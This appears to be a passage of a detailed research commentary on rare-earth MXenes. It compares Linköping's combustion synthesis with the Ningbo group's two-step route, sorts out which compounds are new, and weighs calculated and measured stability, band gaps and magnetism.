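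These methods are hard to compare with combustion because they make different materials. Nearly all of the etching and vapour work has been on titanium and other transition metals, while the combustion study made only compounds of yttrium and the lanthanides. The Ningbo group's method, the other recent route to such compounds, takes two steps and still needs high temperatures.

It is also unclear whether combustion could make the titanium MXenes that most applications use. Titanium carbide (TiC) is very stable, and Bhalli and colleagues describe it as a persistent competitor even in the synthesis of titanium MAX phases. A burning mixture of titanium, carbon and a halogen source might turn into TiC instead of an MXene. Until someone tries it, combustion is best seen as a fast way to make rare-earth MXenes rather than a replacement for hydrofluoric acid.

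### Larger batches

The preprint calls the method scalable, but its main text does not report a batch size or tests with increasingly large batches. The claim is based mostly on experience with other materials. Bhalli and colleagues explain that larger batches often burn better because they have less surface area relative to their volume. Doubling every dimension of a pellet increases its weight eightfold but its surface area only fourfold, so each gram loses heat half as fast. The combustion front becomes hotter and faster, and more of the mixture reacts.

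Extra heat could be a problem for the yttrium compounds, because the bromide improved when the team slowed its reaction down, and a larger batch would tend to speed it up again. A kilogram would also contain enough bromine to fill more than 500 litres at the peak temperature, so a simple lid would not contain it.

The fluoride reacts less violently, but PTFE can make combustion hard to control. In experiments by Bhalli and colleagues on a MAX phase with five metals, the combustion front moved at 1.65 millimetres per second when the mixture contained 2 per cent PTFE by weight. With 5 per cent, the speed rose to 25 millimetres per second and the mixture underwent a thermal explosion, meaning that it reacted almost all at once. The Y2CF2 mixture contains 22 per cent. The two mixtures are too different to predict the behaviour of one from the other, and the team's pellets stayed intact, but these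 results are a reason to increase the batch size gradually.

Many uses would also require separating the sheets, which could bring back some of the hazards that combustion avoids. In *Delamination of Chlorine-Terminated MXene Produced Using Molten Salt Etching*, Zhang, Shevchuk and colleagues (2024) explain that halogen-covered sheets stick together strongly and repel water. Chemists usually separated them with n-butyllithium, which can catch fire in air, or sodium hydride, which reacts violently with water. Newer methods are milder. In *Synthesis of Chlorine‐Terminated MXenes by Dry Selective Extraction with TiCl4*, Davis, LaBelle and colleagues separated sheets of Ti3C2Cl2 with lithium in organic solvents. A similar treatment might suit the rare-earth bromides, since it avoids water.

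## The eleven new rare-earth MXenes and who made them first

The Linköping team made 17 compounds by combustion. Three contain yttrium: Y2CF2, Y2CCl2 and Y2CBr2. The other 14 are the fluorides (M2CF2) and bromides (M2CBr2) of seven lanthanides: praseodymium (Pr), neodymium (Nd), samarium (Sm), gadolinium (Gd), terbium (Tb), holmium (Ho) and thulium (Tm). Y2CF2 was already known and five others came from the Treasure Chest, which leaves 11 new ones.

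Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues don't name the 11 in their text, but they can be inferred from the paper's catalogue of old compounds, which includes Y2CCl2, Y2CBr2, Gd2CF2, Gd2CBr2 and Ho2CF2. Taking away those five and Y2CF2 leaves exactly 11 candidates: the fluorides and bromides of praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, terbium and thulium, plus Ho2CBr2.

Only praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium appear to be new metals for carbides of this type, although the preprint's introduction says that the study adds seven rare-earth elements to the MXene family. The holmium compound Ho2CF2 dates from 1992, and the Ningbo group had already made a terbium compound. Other chemists had published the gadolinium bromide in 1985 and the fluoride in 1991, so gadolinium also doesn't belong in the abstract's list of seven lanthanides in the new compounds.

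The table lists the earliest report of each compound in the two preprints and the older papers that the Linköping team cites. A dash means that these sources contain no report of anyone making the compound.

| Metal | Fluoride | Chloride | Bromide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yttrium | 2019 | 1986 | 1995 |
| Praseodymium | Linköping | – | Linköping |
| Neodymium | Linköping | – | Linköping |
| Samarium | Linköping | – | Linköping |
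| Gadolinium | 1991 | 1994 | 1985 |
| Terbium | Linköping | Ningbo | Linköping, or possibly Ningbo |
| Dysprosium | – | Ningbo | Possibly Ningbo |
| Holmium | 1992 | Ningbo | Linköping, or possibly Ningbo |
| Erbium | – | Ningbo | Ningbo |
| Thulium | Linköping | – | Linköping |
| Lutetium | – | 1987 | Possibly Ningbo |

Theorists had expected some of these compounds. In *Two-Dimensional Half-Metallic and Semiconducting Lanthanide-Based MXenes*, Bai, Xue and colleagues (2022) calculated the properties of fluorine-covered sheets for 12 lanthanides, including the metals in all five of the new fluorides. One of the theorists, Qing Huang, was later a corresponding author of the Ningbo preprint.

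### Evidence that the compounds exist

Of the new compounds, the Linköping preprint gives the most detail on Tm2CF2, Ho2CBr2 and Pr2CBr2. X-ray diffraction showed that the repeating block of Tm2CF2 is 3.61 ångströms wide and 6.25 high, close to the calculated height of 6.22. Both dimensions are slightly smaller than those of Ho2CF2 (3.64 and 6.32), as expected, because thulium ions are about 2 per cent smaller than holmium ions.

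Side-on electron microscope images of Tm2CF2 show thin layers in a regular stack, in the positions the model predicts. But they mainly show the metal, because an atom's brightness in such images rises roughly with its atomic number to the power of 1.7. A column of fluorine atoms (atomic number 9) should be only about 3 per cent as bright as a column of thulium atoms (69), and carbon is fainter still.

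The evidence for fluorine and carbon comes from other tests. The team used an electron beam to make the material emit X-rays, which identify its elements, and found about equal numbers of thulium and fluorine atoms in the layered material. If the beam covered many grains at once, this would be weak evidence that the layers contain fluorine, because the starting mixture has the same ratio of the two elements. A measurement within a single layered grain would be better evidence.

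Raman spectroscopy, which uses laser light to measure how the atoms in a crystal vibrate, gave peaks close to those calculated for Tm2CF2. The material is also a semiconductor, which again suggests that it contains carbon. As in Y2CF2, carbon takes four of the six electrons that the metal atoms give up, and without it the sheets would probably conduct like a metal.

Bromine is much easier to see because, by the same rule, it should be about a third as bright as holmium. The images of Ho2CBr2 show it on the faces of the sheets. Ho2CBr2 also has a slightly smaller block than the long-known Gd2CBr2, as expected from its smaller metal ion.

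The images of Pr2CBr2 show the same layers, again with visible bromine, which is valuable evidence because praseodymium is one of the metals the Ningbo group thought unsuitable. The preprint's caption also labels the holmium images as Pr2CBr2, probably by mistake, since the text identifies them as Ho2CBr2 and uses them to illustrate that compound's dimensions.

The team put its diffraction, composition and microscope data for the other eight new compounds in the supplement. The main text doesn't include the compounds' purity.

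### Purity and stability in air

Only about 54 per cent of the crystalline product in the thulium sample was Tm2CF2. The rest was thulium fluoride (TmF3) and a carbide, Tm2C3. Y2CF2 had reached about 90 per cent after the researchers added extra carbon to the mixture.

The by-products suggest why the same approach may not have worked as well for thulium. To have equal numbers of thulium and fluorine atoms, the sample would need one unit of TmF3 for every unit of Tm2C3. Together they have one carbon atom per thulium atom, twice the ratio in Tm2CF2. The mixture therefore probably had extra carbon, some of which went into Tm2C3 instead of the MXene. A smaller excess of carbon or a longer time at high temperature might help.

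An impure sample can still show that a compound exists, but measurements on the whole powder are harder to interpret. When nearly half of a sample is something else, its colour and light absorption may not come from the MXene alone.

Air changes Tm2CF2 visibly. The fresh powder is green, but it turns light red and appears to swell. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues put this down to oxidation or hydrolysis (a reaction with water). If water is responsible, the reaction could be:

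Tm2CF2 + 4H2O → 2Tm(OH)2F + CH4

The carbon would leave as methane, as it does when aluminium carbide reacts with water. Hydroxides are usually less dense than the compounds they replace, which would explain the swelling.

The damage takes time to spread through the grains. The team exposed one sample to air for about 10 seconds while moving it into a microscope and found very little oxygen in it. Diffraction still detected the MXene after a month in air, though the preprint's main text doesn't give the amount left. The researchers keep their powders in argon. The Ningbo group also worked under argon and describes its products as sensitive to moisture, so any device made from these materials would probably need a protective coating.

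### How the Ningbo group made its compounds

The Ningbo group wanted lanthanide MXenes because lanthanides can be magnetic, but they couldn't make them with the usual etching method. *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* explains that there were no suitable MAX phases with a lanthanide as the only metal. Chemists had made MAX phases that combine molybdenum with a lanthanide, but etching them with acid removed the lanthanide along with the aluminium, leaving a sheet of molybdenum carbide with regularly spaced holes.

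The group therefore built its compounds up in two steps, starting with a lanthanide monohalide, which has one halogen atom per metal atom. For erbium chloride, the reactions are:

2Er + CuCl2 → 2ErCl + Cu

2ErCl + C → Er2CCl2

Like the zirconium monochloride that Corbett's group studied, ErCl has the layers of a MXene without the carbon in the middle. According to the Ningbo group, each erbium atom gives one of its three available electrons to chlorine, and the other two stay between the metal layers. Two erbium atoms therefore have four spare electrons, the number a carbon atom needs to become a C4− ion. The positively charged metal layers then attract the carbon ion into the space between them.

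In their news report on the *Nature* version, 夏 and 黄 add that the spare electrons help hold the two metal layers together. When graphite takes these electrons, the bond weakens and carbon can enter more easily.

The researchers tested the electron count by varying the proportions of the ingredients. Only the mixture for ErCl produced the MXene. As expected, the mixtures for ErCl2 and ErCl3 left unreacted graphite and erbium trichloride, because extra chlorine takes electrons that the carbon needs.

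They also watched the reaction with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. They heated the ingredients from 26 to 950 °C at 3 degrees per minute, over about five hours. ErCl formed between 230 and 670 °C, with layers about 9.4 ångströms apart, judging by the angle of its reflection. At higher temperatures, the signal from graphite disappeared and the layers moved further apart. Both changes are consistent with carbon entering an existing structure.

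The equations start from pure lanthanide metals, but the group used lanthanide hydrides, which contain two hydrogen atoms per metal atom. Schleid and Meyer's 1987 paper on Lu2CCl2 described a lutetium monochloride stabilised by hydrogen. Some of the Ningbo monohalides may therefore have had hydrogen between their metal layers, which carbon later replaced. If so, the first step would need a different explanation, but the final product would be the same.

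The preparation was much slower than combustion. The researchers pressed the metal hydride and copper halide into a disc, sealed it in an evacuated quartz tube with graphite, and kept it in a furnace for 12 hours. The reaction also leaves one copper atom for every unit of MXene, whereas a perfect combustion reaction would leave no by-product. For Er2CCl2, copper would make up about 13 per cent of the product by weight even if everything reacted perfectly, and the preprint describes no step to remove it.

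The evidence for Er2CCl2 is good. Its diffraction pattern fits the same structure as Y2CCl2, and a microscope image shows the expected order of atoms. The grains contain about equal numbers of erbium and chlorine atoms. The energy needed to knock electrons out of the erbium was 169.2 electronvolts, between the values for erbium metal (167.6) and erbium trichloride (170.2). This suggests each erbium atom has lost nearly three electrons. Another signal came from erbium-carbon bonds.

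### Which compounds overlap

The Ningbo group describes its compounds with a general formula that covers gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium, each with chlorine or bromine. Taken literally, the formula gives 12 compounds, including Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2, which are also among Linköping's 11.

However, the group may have made only one bromide. Er2CBr2 is the only bromide that the Ningbo preprint describes individually. The preprint's main text refers to five supplementary figures for the chlorides other than Er2CCl2, but only one for a bromide. It also refers to six tables of magnetic data, which would cover the chlorides of the five magnetic metals (all except lutetium) plus Er2CBr2. A full set of chlorides and bromides would need ten.

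If this is correct, the Ningbo preprint doesn't overlap with Linköping's 11. It would also weaken the suggestion that the five compounds missing from Linköping's count of 33 are the ones made in Ningbo, because that suggestion requires the Ningbo group to have made Gd2CBr2.

The *Nature* version came out on 22 July 2026 and may cover a different set. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026) says the group made "six previously unreported lanthanide MXenes" with chlorine or bromine on their surfaces, but doesn't name them. The band gaps it gives are all larger than those in the preprint, so the compounds or the measurements must have changed.

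The six may be the chlorides of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium, plus Er2CBr2. These match the six tables in the preprint, and the academy describes the materials as ferromagnetic, which would rule out Lu2CCl2. If so, Gd2CCl2 was not new, because Schleid and Meyer had reported it in 1994. According to the Ningbo preprint, no one had reported trying to make lanthanide MXenes, and its references include neither of Schleid and Meyer's papers on these compounds.

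In either case, at most two of Linköping's 11 MXenes, Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2, could appear in both studies, unless the *Nature* version of the Ningbo preprint added others. The preprint includes no fluorides and no MXenes of praseodymium, neodymium, samarium or thulium.

There is weak evidence that those two don't overlap either. In October, three months after the *Nature* paper, Linköping University still gave the number of new MXenes as 11, although the number of overlooked ones had fallen from 38 to 33. If two of the 11 had already appeared in the *Nature* paper, the Linköping team would have had a reason to reduce the number of new ones too.

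### Who deserves credit

The Linköping preprint could have given the Ningbo group more credit. It mentions the earlier work only as "structural data" for Er2CCl2 in a repository, although the Ningbo preprint describes the complete synthesis of compounds of six lanthanides, with magnetic and optical measurements. The two groups already knew each other, since Rosén and Huang had co-authored two 2019 papers on MXenes that the Linköping preprint cites.

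The preprint also overstates how many compounds are still unmade. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues calculated the stability of 45 compounds of yttrium and the lanthanides and predicted that 43 would be stable. They subtracted the 17 they had made and called the other 26 "hypothetical phases". But those 26 include Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2, which are in the preprint's own catalogue of old compounds. They also include four other chlorides and a bromide from the Ningbo preprint, so at least seven of the 26 already existed.

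The university credits the team with showing that rare-earth metals can replace other metals in MXenes and make them magnetic. The Ningbo group had reported this two years earlier, and chemists had been making similar compounds since the 1980s without calling them MXenes.

The Linköping team's claim to have been first is strongest for the nine compounds outside the possible overlap, especially those containing the four metals that are new to this structure. Even this claim is hard to prove, because the team could have missed an old paper on "Tb2Br2C", for instance, just as the databases lacked the papers on Y2CBr2 and Gd2CBr2.

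### Can the lighter lanthanides form MXenes?

The two groups appear to disagree about six of the new compounds, the fluorides and bromides of praseodymium, neodymium and samarium. According to the Ningbo preprint, the lanthanides from lanthanum to europium have large atoms that tend to bond to many neighbours, so they do not readily form MXenes and tend to form three-dimensional crystals instead, such as La3CBr3.

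That statement is based on other chemists' papers, and the Ningbo group reports no failed attempt to make such a MXene. The group used lanthanum and neodymium only in experiments with oxygen in place of carbon.

The size argument is also stronger for some of these metals than for others. Lanthanide ions shrink gradually along the series. By standard ionic radii, lanthanum is about 10 per cent larger than gadolinium, praseodymium about 6 per cent and samarium only 2 per cent, so it would be surprising if gadolinium formed these sheets easily and samarium didn't form them at all.

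Europium has a different problem, because it often gives up two electrons instead of three. Two such europium atoms supply four electrons, and the halogens take two, which leaves two for a carbon atom that needs four. The Linköping team reports no europium compound, though its calculations predict that europium MXenes would be stable.

The choice of halogen matters too. In a bromide, each metal atom has six neighbours, three carbon atoms and three bromine atoms. In a fluoride, each metal atom also bonds to a fluorine atom in the next sheet, and having seven neighbours should suit a large atom better. The Ningbo group worked only with chlorine and bromine, so Linköping's three light fluorides don't really contradict its findings, but the three bromides could.

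Linköping's calculations suggest that those bromides are possible but less stable. A common measure of stability is how much energy a compound would release by breaking down into the most stable combination of other compounds. The preprint gives 0.12 electronvolts per atom for Pr2CBr2, compared with 0.09 for Tb2CBr2, 0.08 for Gd2CBr2 and 0.07 for Ho2CBr2. The praseodymium compound, which has the largest metal ion of the four, is the least stable. The team predicted that only two of the 45 compounds, La2CCl2 and La2CBr2, would be unstable, which largely agrees with the other group's findings on lanthanum.

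A value of 0.12 doesn't rule a compound out. Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon made Gd2CBr2 in 1985, and its value of 0.08 is not much lower. Errors in the calculation should affect similar compounds in similar ways, so the order of the four is probably more reliable than the exact values.

Speed may explain why combustion succeeded. A lanthanum MXene could turn into the three-dimensional compound by losing a third of its carbon:

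3La2CBr2 → 2La3CBr3 + C

If the same reaction is possible for praseodymium, the atoms would have to rearrange into a different crystal, which takes time at high temperature. The Ningbo method keeps the material in a furnace for 12 hours, while a combustion product cools within minutes. Combustion may therefore preserve a compound that a furnace would destroy.

The light bromides may also make up only a small part of the combustion product. The images of Pr2CBr2 show that some grains have the right structure, but not how common those grains are. If the yield is low, the Ningbo group's statement that these metals do not "readily" form MXenes could still be correct.

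Chemists could test the effect of speed by sealing Pr2CBr2 from the combustion method in a tube, heating it for 12 hours at the temperatures the Ningbo group used, and measuring its diffraction pattern again. If the MXene turned into another compound, rapid cooling would be the likely reason the Linköping team could make it.

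## What the new MXenes are predicted and measured to do

The figure of 0.12 electronvolts (eV) per atom for Pr2CBr2 comes from DFT calculations on 45 possible MXenes, which combine 15 metals with fluorine, chlorine or bromine. The metals are yttrium and 14 of the 15 lanthanides, presumably all except promethium, which is radioactive. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues checked each compound's stability in three ways and calculated its band gap and magnetic order. The few band gaps the team reports measuring agree well with its calculations. The magnetic calculations conflict with the Ningbo group's measurements.

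### Energy above the convex hull

To find how much energy a compound would release by breaking down, researchers plot the energy of every known compound of the same elements against its composition. The lower boundary of this plot, called the convex hull, joins the most stable compounds. A compound's height above the hull is the energy it would release per atom, so a compound on the hull would release none.

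Suppose that Pr2CBr2 competes only with a mixture of Pr3CBr3 and carbon:

3Pr2CBr2 → 2Pr3CBr3 + C

Each side has 15 atoms, and 14 of those on the right belong to Pr3CBr3. If Pr3CBr3 has an energy of −1.50 eV per atom relative to its elements, and pure carbon counts as zero, the mixture has 14/15 × (−1.50), or −1.40. If Pr2CBr2 has −1.28, it lies 0.12 above the hull. (The energies are invented to match the preprint's 0.12.)

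The team accepted any compound within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull, because chemists have made many compounds in that range. The preprint's chart of results has colours only for compounds on the hull or up to 0.2 eV per atom above it, so all 45 apparently passed.

Biby and Musgrave use the same limit for nitrides but only 0.07 for carbides. The preprint gives heights for four bromides, ranging from 0.07 to 0.12. The team made all four, although the stricter limit would have ruled out all but the holmium compound, so 0.07 looks too strict for this family. But these bromides only support a limit of about 0.12, and the preprint's main text gives no example between 0.12 and 0.2.

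The heights are uncertain. In Biby and Musgrave's comparison with another database, the heights differed by an average of 0.08 eV per atom, as much as the height of Gd2CBr2.

Heat can also change which compound or mixture is most stable, because these energies apply at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, the most stable one has the lowest free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. To make up 0.12 eV per atom at 2,000 K, Pr2CBr2's entropy would have to be higher by 0.00006 eV per kelvin per atom, about 0.7 times the Boltzmann constant. That is a large difference between solids, so heat alone probably doesn't explain why the compound formed, and rapid cooling may have trapped it.

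### Vibrations and stretching

The team calculated how the atoms vibrate to check whether they would stay in their modeled positions, which the convex hull doesn't show. In a simple vibration, ω² = k/m, where ω is the frequency, k is the stiffness of the force pulling an atom back and m is the atom's mass. If k is negative, the force pushes the atom further away and ω is the square root of a negative number. Such an "imaginary" frequency means that the crystal would rearrange itself.

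Only La2CCl2 and La2CBr2 had imaginary frequencies. La2CF2 had none, which fits the idea that a large metal atom benefits from the extra fluorine neighbour in the next sheet.

Raman measurements partially check these calculations. For Y2CF2, the team predicted a strong vibration at 245 cm⁻¹ (a unit of frequency) and measured it at 254 cm⁻¹. Because bond stiffness depends on the square of the frequency, the real bonds are about 7 per cent stiffer than the calculated ones. The preprint attributes this to the real crystal being slightly more compact than the model.

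A crystal must also resist being stretched, squeezed or sheared as a whole. The team calculated each compound's elastic constants, which measure this resistance, and checked that every small deformation would raise its energy. One condition is C11 > |C12|, where C11 is the stiffness when the sheets stretch in one direction and C12 describes how much that stretch pulls on them sideways. All 45 compounds appear to have passed.

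That leaves 43 compounds predicted to be stable. The team made 17 of them, and at least 24 have been made in total, including those made by other chemists. This is a weak test of the method because the calculations predicted that nearly every candidate would be stable. Trying to make La2CBr2 by combustion would be more informative because, according to the calculations, it should fail.

### Why bare MXenes are less stable

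Biby and Musgrave's result that none of 1,040 MXenes should be stable under ordinary conditions does not necessarily contradict these predictions, because they studied single sheets with nothing on their surfaces, unlike the MXenes considered here. They also included scandium and yttrium but no lanthanides.

In a bare M2C sheet, each metal atom has three carbon neighbours on one side and none on the other. The missing neighbours leave unused "dangling" bonds, which raise the energy. The scandium sheet, Sc2C, lies 0.40 eV per atom above the hull, and the molybdenum and tantalum sheets lie about 1.0 eV per atom above it. Even Sc2C is more than three times as far above the hull as Pr2CBr2. Adding a halogen layer gives each metal atom three more neighbours and removes most of the extra energy.

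Thicker sheets are less affected because a smaller share of their metal atoms are at a surface (half in M4C3, compared with all in M2C). Biby and Musgrave found that thicker sheets generally need less heat to become stable.

Stacking also affects stability, by an amount that depends on the halogen. Druffel and colleagues calculated the energy needed to pull the layers apart. For a repeating block about 3.7 ångströms wide with five atoms in it, this works out at roughly 0.02 eV per atom for Y2CCl2 and 0.13 eV per atom for Y2CF2. A single sheet would therefore be almost as stable as the stack for the chloride, but noticeably less stable for the fluoride.

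Biby and Musgrave also looked for conditions that would stabilise the bare sheets. Temperatures between 500 and 2,000 K would stabilise 115 of them, and a pressure of 10 gigapascals (about 100,000 atmospheres) would stabilise 23. Among those with only one metal, scandium and yttrium appeared most often. This is mildly encouraging for the lanthanides, which are chemically similar to those two metals.

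### Measuring a band gap with reflected light

A semiconductor absorbs light strongly only if each photon has at least as much energy as the band gap. Dividing 1,240 by the gap in electronvolts gives the longest wavelength, in nanometres, that the material should absorb strongly. For Y2CF2, which has a measured gap of 2.09 eV, that is 593 nanometres, in the orange part of the spectrum.

Powders scatter light, so chemists measure how much light a powder reflects at each wavelength. The Kubelka–Munk function, F = (1 − R)²/2R, converts the reflected share R into a measure of absorption. If R drops from 50 to 10 per cent, F rises from 0.25 to 4.05, which means the powder absorbs about 16 times as strongly.

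The last step is a Tauc plot, which graphs (F × photon energy)ⁿ against photon energy. The gap is the photon energy at which the straight, rising part of the curve would reach zero if extended. The exponent n is 2 for a direct gap, which an electron can cross by absorbing light alone, and ½ for an indirect gap, which also requires a vibration of the crystal. Using the wrong exponent or extending a different part of the curve changes the estimated gap.

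| Compound | Group | Measured gap (eV) | Calculated gap (eV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y2CF2 | Linköping | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| Tm2CF2 | Linköping | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Gd2CCl2 | Ningbo, preprint | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Lu2CCl2 | Ningbo, preprint | 1.22 | 1.01 |

The two Linköping results look sound, and Druffel and colleagues had measured a similar gap of 1.9 eV in Y2CF2. But both fresh powders are green, which is puzzling because a material with a gap near 2.1 eV absorbs green and blue light and would normally look orange or red. Something in the powders must also absorb red light. Defects or by-products could be responsible, especially in the impure thulium sample.

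The Ningbo figures show that a close match between theory and experiment can mislead. *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* reports measured band gaps of 0.32 to 1.22 eV. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the *Nature* version reports 1.26 to 1.71 eV, so the two ranges don't overlap. If Gd2CCl2 is in both versions, its measured gap at least tripled, and the earlier match with theory must have been partly luck.

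The *Nature* range agrees better with Linköping's calculations, which put most of the 45 gaps between 1 and 2 eV. Common DFT formulas tend to underestimate gaps, but the Linköping team used HSE06, a slower one that usually corrects much of this error. Leftover copper from the Ningbo synthesis might have lowered the early measurements, because metals absorb light of any energy.

### Why most MXenes conduct like metals and these do not

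The difference depends on how many electrons the metal atoms have left over. The carbon and halogen atoms in any halogen-covered M2CT2 take six electrons in total, as in Y2CF2. If each metal atom can supply v electrons, 2v − 6 are left over.

Yttrium and most lanthanides supply three electrons per atom, which leaves none over. Titanium and zirconium supply four, leaving two per formula unit, and niobium supplies five, leaving four. The leftover electrons can move through the metal layers and carry a current. This fits the metallic behaviour that the Iowa chemists found in Zr2CCl2.

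The termination can change the number of spare electrons. An oxygen atom takes two electrons, so Ti2CO2 has none left over, and theorists expect it to be a semiconductor. Without any termination, even the rare-earth sheets have two spare electrons, and nearly all of Biby and Musgrave's bare sheets have little or no band gap.

Lanthanides also have electrons in 4f orbitals, but these are close to the nucleus and usually can't carry a current. In the Linköping calculations, the 4f electrons lie about 6 eV below the highest filled energy level in Nd2CF2 and 10 eV below it in Gd2CF2.

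Cerium and ytterbium are exceptions because their f-electrons lie close to that level and mix with carbon's electrons. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues describe several of their compounds as half-metals. An electron's spin points up or down, and a half-metal conducts electrons of one spin but has a band gap for the other, so it could filter electrons by spin. Bai and colleagues had also predicted half-metals among single lanthanide sheets in 2022. The Linköping team did not make a cerium or ytterbium MXene.

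The Ningbo group also measured the resistivity of its compounds, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives as 0.329 to 36.1 ohm-centimetres at room temperature. Pure silicon has a resistivity of more than 200,000 ohm-centimetres, even though its band gap is smaller, at 1.12 eV. The Ningbo samples must therefore contain many extra charge carriers, which defects or impurities could supply. Copper might again be partly responsible.

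### How f-electrons make a material magnetic

An electron's spin makes it a tiny magnet. The magnetism of two electrons in the same orbital cancels out, so an atom's spin magnetism comes from its unpaired electrons. A lanthanide atom can have up to seven unpaired 4f electrons, and gadolinium has all seven after losing three electrons. The Linköping researchers calculated a magnetic moment of 6.9 Bohr magnetons for each gadolinium atom, where one Bohr magneton is about the moment of a single electron's spin. Yttrium, lanthanum and lutetium have no unpaired f-electrons, so their compounds don't have this kind of magnetism.

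The calculated moments count only spin, but the electrons' motion around the nucleus can add a lot more. *Tunable inter-bilayer magnetic correlations and candidate multipolar physics*, a 2026 paper on layered dysprosium compounds, gives the full moment of a dysprosium ion as 10 Bohr magnetons, although the ion has only five unpaired electrons.

Whether a material with large moments is a magnet depends on how those moments line up. In a ferromagnet such as iron, neighbouring moments point the same way and add up, while in an antiferromagnet they point in opposite directions and cancel. Heat destroys this order above the Curie temperature in a ferromagnet and above the Néel temperature in an antiferromagnet.

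Magnetism of either kind is rare in MXenes. According to the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray research facility in California, the chromium titanium carbide Cr2TiC2Tx becomes a spin glass below about 30 K, meaning its magnetic moments freeze in random directions.

### Predicted and measured magnetism

The Linköping team predicted the magnetic order by calculating the energy of several arrangements of the magnetic moments and choosing the one with the lowest energy. They predicted that the cerium, neodymium, erbium and ytterbium compounds are ferromagnetic and that most of the other magnetic compounds are antiferromagnetic. The predicted order depended mainly on the metal and hardly at all on the halogen.

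The preprint reports no magnetic measurements of the team's samples. Linköping University's account of the *Science* version mentions none either, and says only that with rare-earth metals, MXenes "can also become magnetic". The preprint does cite one measurement from 1992, by Cockcroft, Kremer and colleagues, who found that Ho2CF2 is antiferromagnetic below 3.7 K.

The Ningbo group measured its compounds of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium at 2 K and found hysteresis in all of them, meaning that their magnetisation depended on the field they had previously been in. The hysteresis disappeared as the compounds warmed up. The group derived Curie temperatures between 36 and 60 K from curves of magnetisation against temperature.

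| Metal | Linköping calculation | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadolinium | Antiferromagnetic | Ferromagnetic (Ningbo) |
| Terbium | Probably antiferromagnetic | Ferromagnetic (Ningbo) |
| Dysprosium | Probably antiferromagnetic | Ferromagnetic (Ningbo) |
| Holmium | Antiferromagnetic | Fluoride antiferromagnetic (1992), chloride ferromagnetic (Ningbo) |
| Erbium | Ferromagnetic | Ferromagnetic (Ningbo) |

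The two groups' calculations disagree as well. The Ningbo group's own DFT work found Gd2CCl2 to be ferromagnetic.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Both holmium results could be correct, since one is for a fluoride and the other for a chloride. The fluoride's sheets are closer together and bonded to each other, which could change how their magnetic moments affect one another. But the halogen hardly matters in the Linköping calculations, so they would have to be wrong on that point.

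Gadolinium compounds can be ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic. The 2026 paper *A Strategy Toward Room Temperature Topological Hall Effect via Local Moment Magnetism* lists 50 of each. Gd5Si4 is a ferromagnet below 336 K, while Gd5Ge4, with germanium in place of silicon, is an antiferromagnet below 128 K. The distances between gadolinium atoms overlap in the two groups, so knowing the metal and its spacing isn't enough to predict the magnetic order.

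The calculations may also be less reliable for magnetism than for stability. *Exploring the magnetic landscape of easily exfoliable two dimensional materials* points out that DFT can describe magnetism poorly because the electrons involved are so localised. At 50 K, the typical thermal energy is about 0.004 eV, so the magnetic arrangements that compete at that temperature probably differ by a few thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom. A small change in how a calculation treats the f-electrons could reverse their energy ranking.

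The Ningbo measurements are also open to question, because hysteresis doesn't prove that a material is a ferromagnet. *Physical properties of R2Co6Al20-δ (R = Gd-Tm, Y) single crystals* (2026) describes an antiferromagnetic terbium compound that still shows a small hysteresis loop, because a strong magnetic field changes the arrangement of its moments.

The narrow range of Curie temperatures is more surprising. In a series of similar lanthanide compounds, the ordering temperature usually follows the de Gennes factor, (g − 1)²J(J + 1), where J is the ion's total angular momentum and g relates J to its magnetic moment. The factor measures how strongly an ion's spin can interact with its neighbours, and is 15.75 for gadolinium and 2.55 for erbium. If the gadolinium compound ordered at 60 K, the erbium one should order at about 10 K, well below the 36 K minimum that the Ningbo group reports.

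One explanation is that something other than the MXene produced part of the signal. The samples could contain leftover monohalides, whose spare electrons might couple the metal atoms' magnetic moments more strongly. Oxygen from traces of air can also freeze inside a magnetometer and cause a false signal at around 50 K, but it would not explain the hysteresis at 2 K. There is no direct evidence for either, and the rule is only approximate.

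Neutron diffraction could resolve the conflict. Neutrons are magnetic, so they scatter from the ordered moments, and an antiferromagnet often produces reflections that a ferromagnet doesn't. Ho2CCl2 would be a good first sample because Ho2CF2 is available for comparison and gadolinium absorbs neutrons too strongly. Until then, the evidence for ferromagnetism is strongest for the erbium compounds, because theory and measurement agree on them.

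### What the materials might be used for

Linköping University names water purification, energy storage, telecommunications and biomedicine as possible uses of MXenes. *Wyjęli z archiwum materiały, które przeżyją drugą młodość* (Kowal, 2026), a Polish news report on the study, lists energy storage, water purification and modern electronics. Neither the preprint nor the university describes testing the new compounds for any of these uses.

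Not all the usual reasons for interest in MXenes apply to the rare-earth compounds. Linköping University (2021) presented MXenes as ultrathin metallic conductors, unlike other two-dimensional materials. Good conduction helps a battery electrode and is essential for blocking electromagnetic interference. The rare-earth compounds are semiconductors, so they would probably perform worse in both uses.

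Weight is another drawback in batteries. If a MXene stores one lithium ion per formula unit, its capacity in milliampere-hours per gram is about 26,800 divided by its formula mass. That gives 150 for Ti2CCl2 but only 53 for Ho2CBr2. Chemists have tested some MXenes made by the Chicago group's direct synthesis, and MRSEC's *Direct Synthesis and CVD of 2D MXenes*, a summary from a US network of research centres, reports excellent lithium-ion storage. The closest result for the rare-earth family is a 2024 study of Y2C in fluoride-ion batteries, which the preprint cites. Y2C is the core of a Y2CF2 sheet, not the finished MXene.

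The new carbides seem poorly suited to water purification because moisture appears to damage them. Rosén has a separate water purification project, funded with 32 million Swedish kronor over five years. Linköping University's *Tailor-made thin materials to remove PFAS from water* (2026) mentions the group's preliminary results for some two-dimensional materials that might remove PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, but doesn't link these materials to the rare-earth MXenes.

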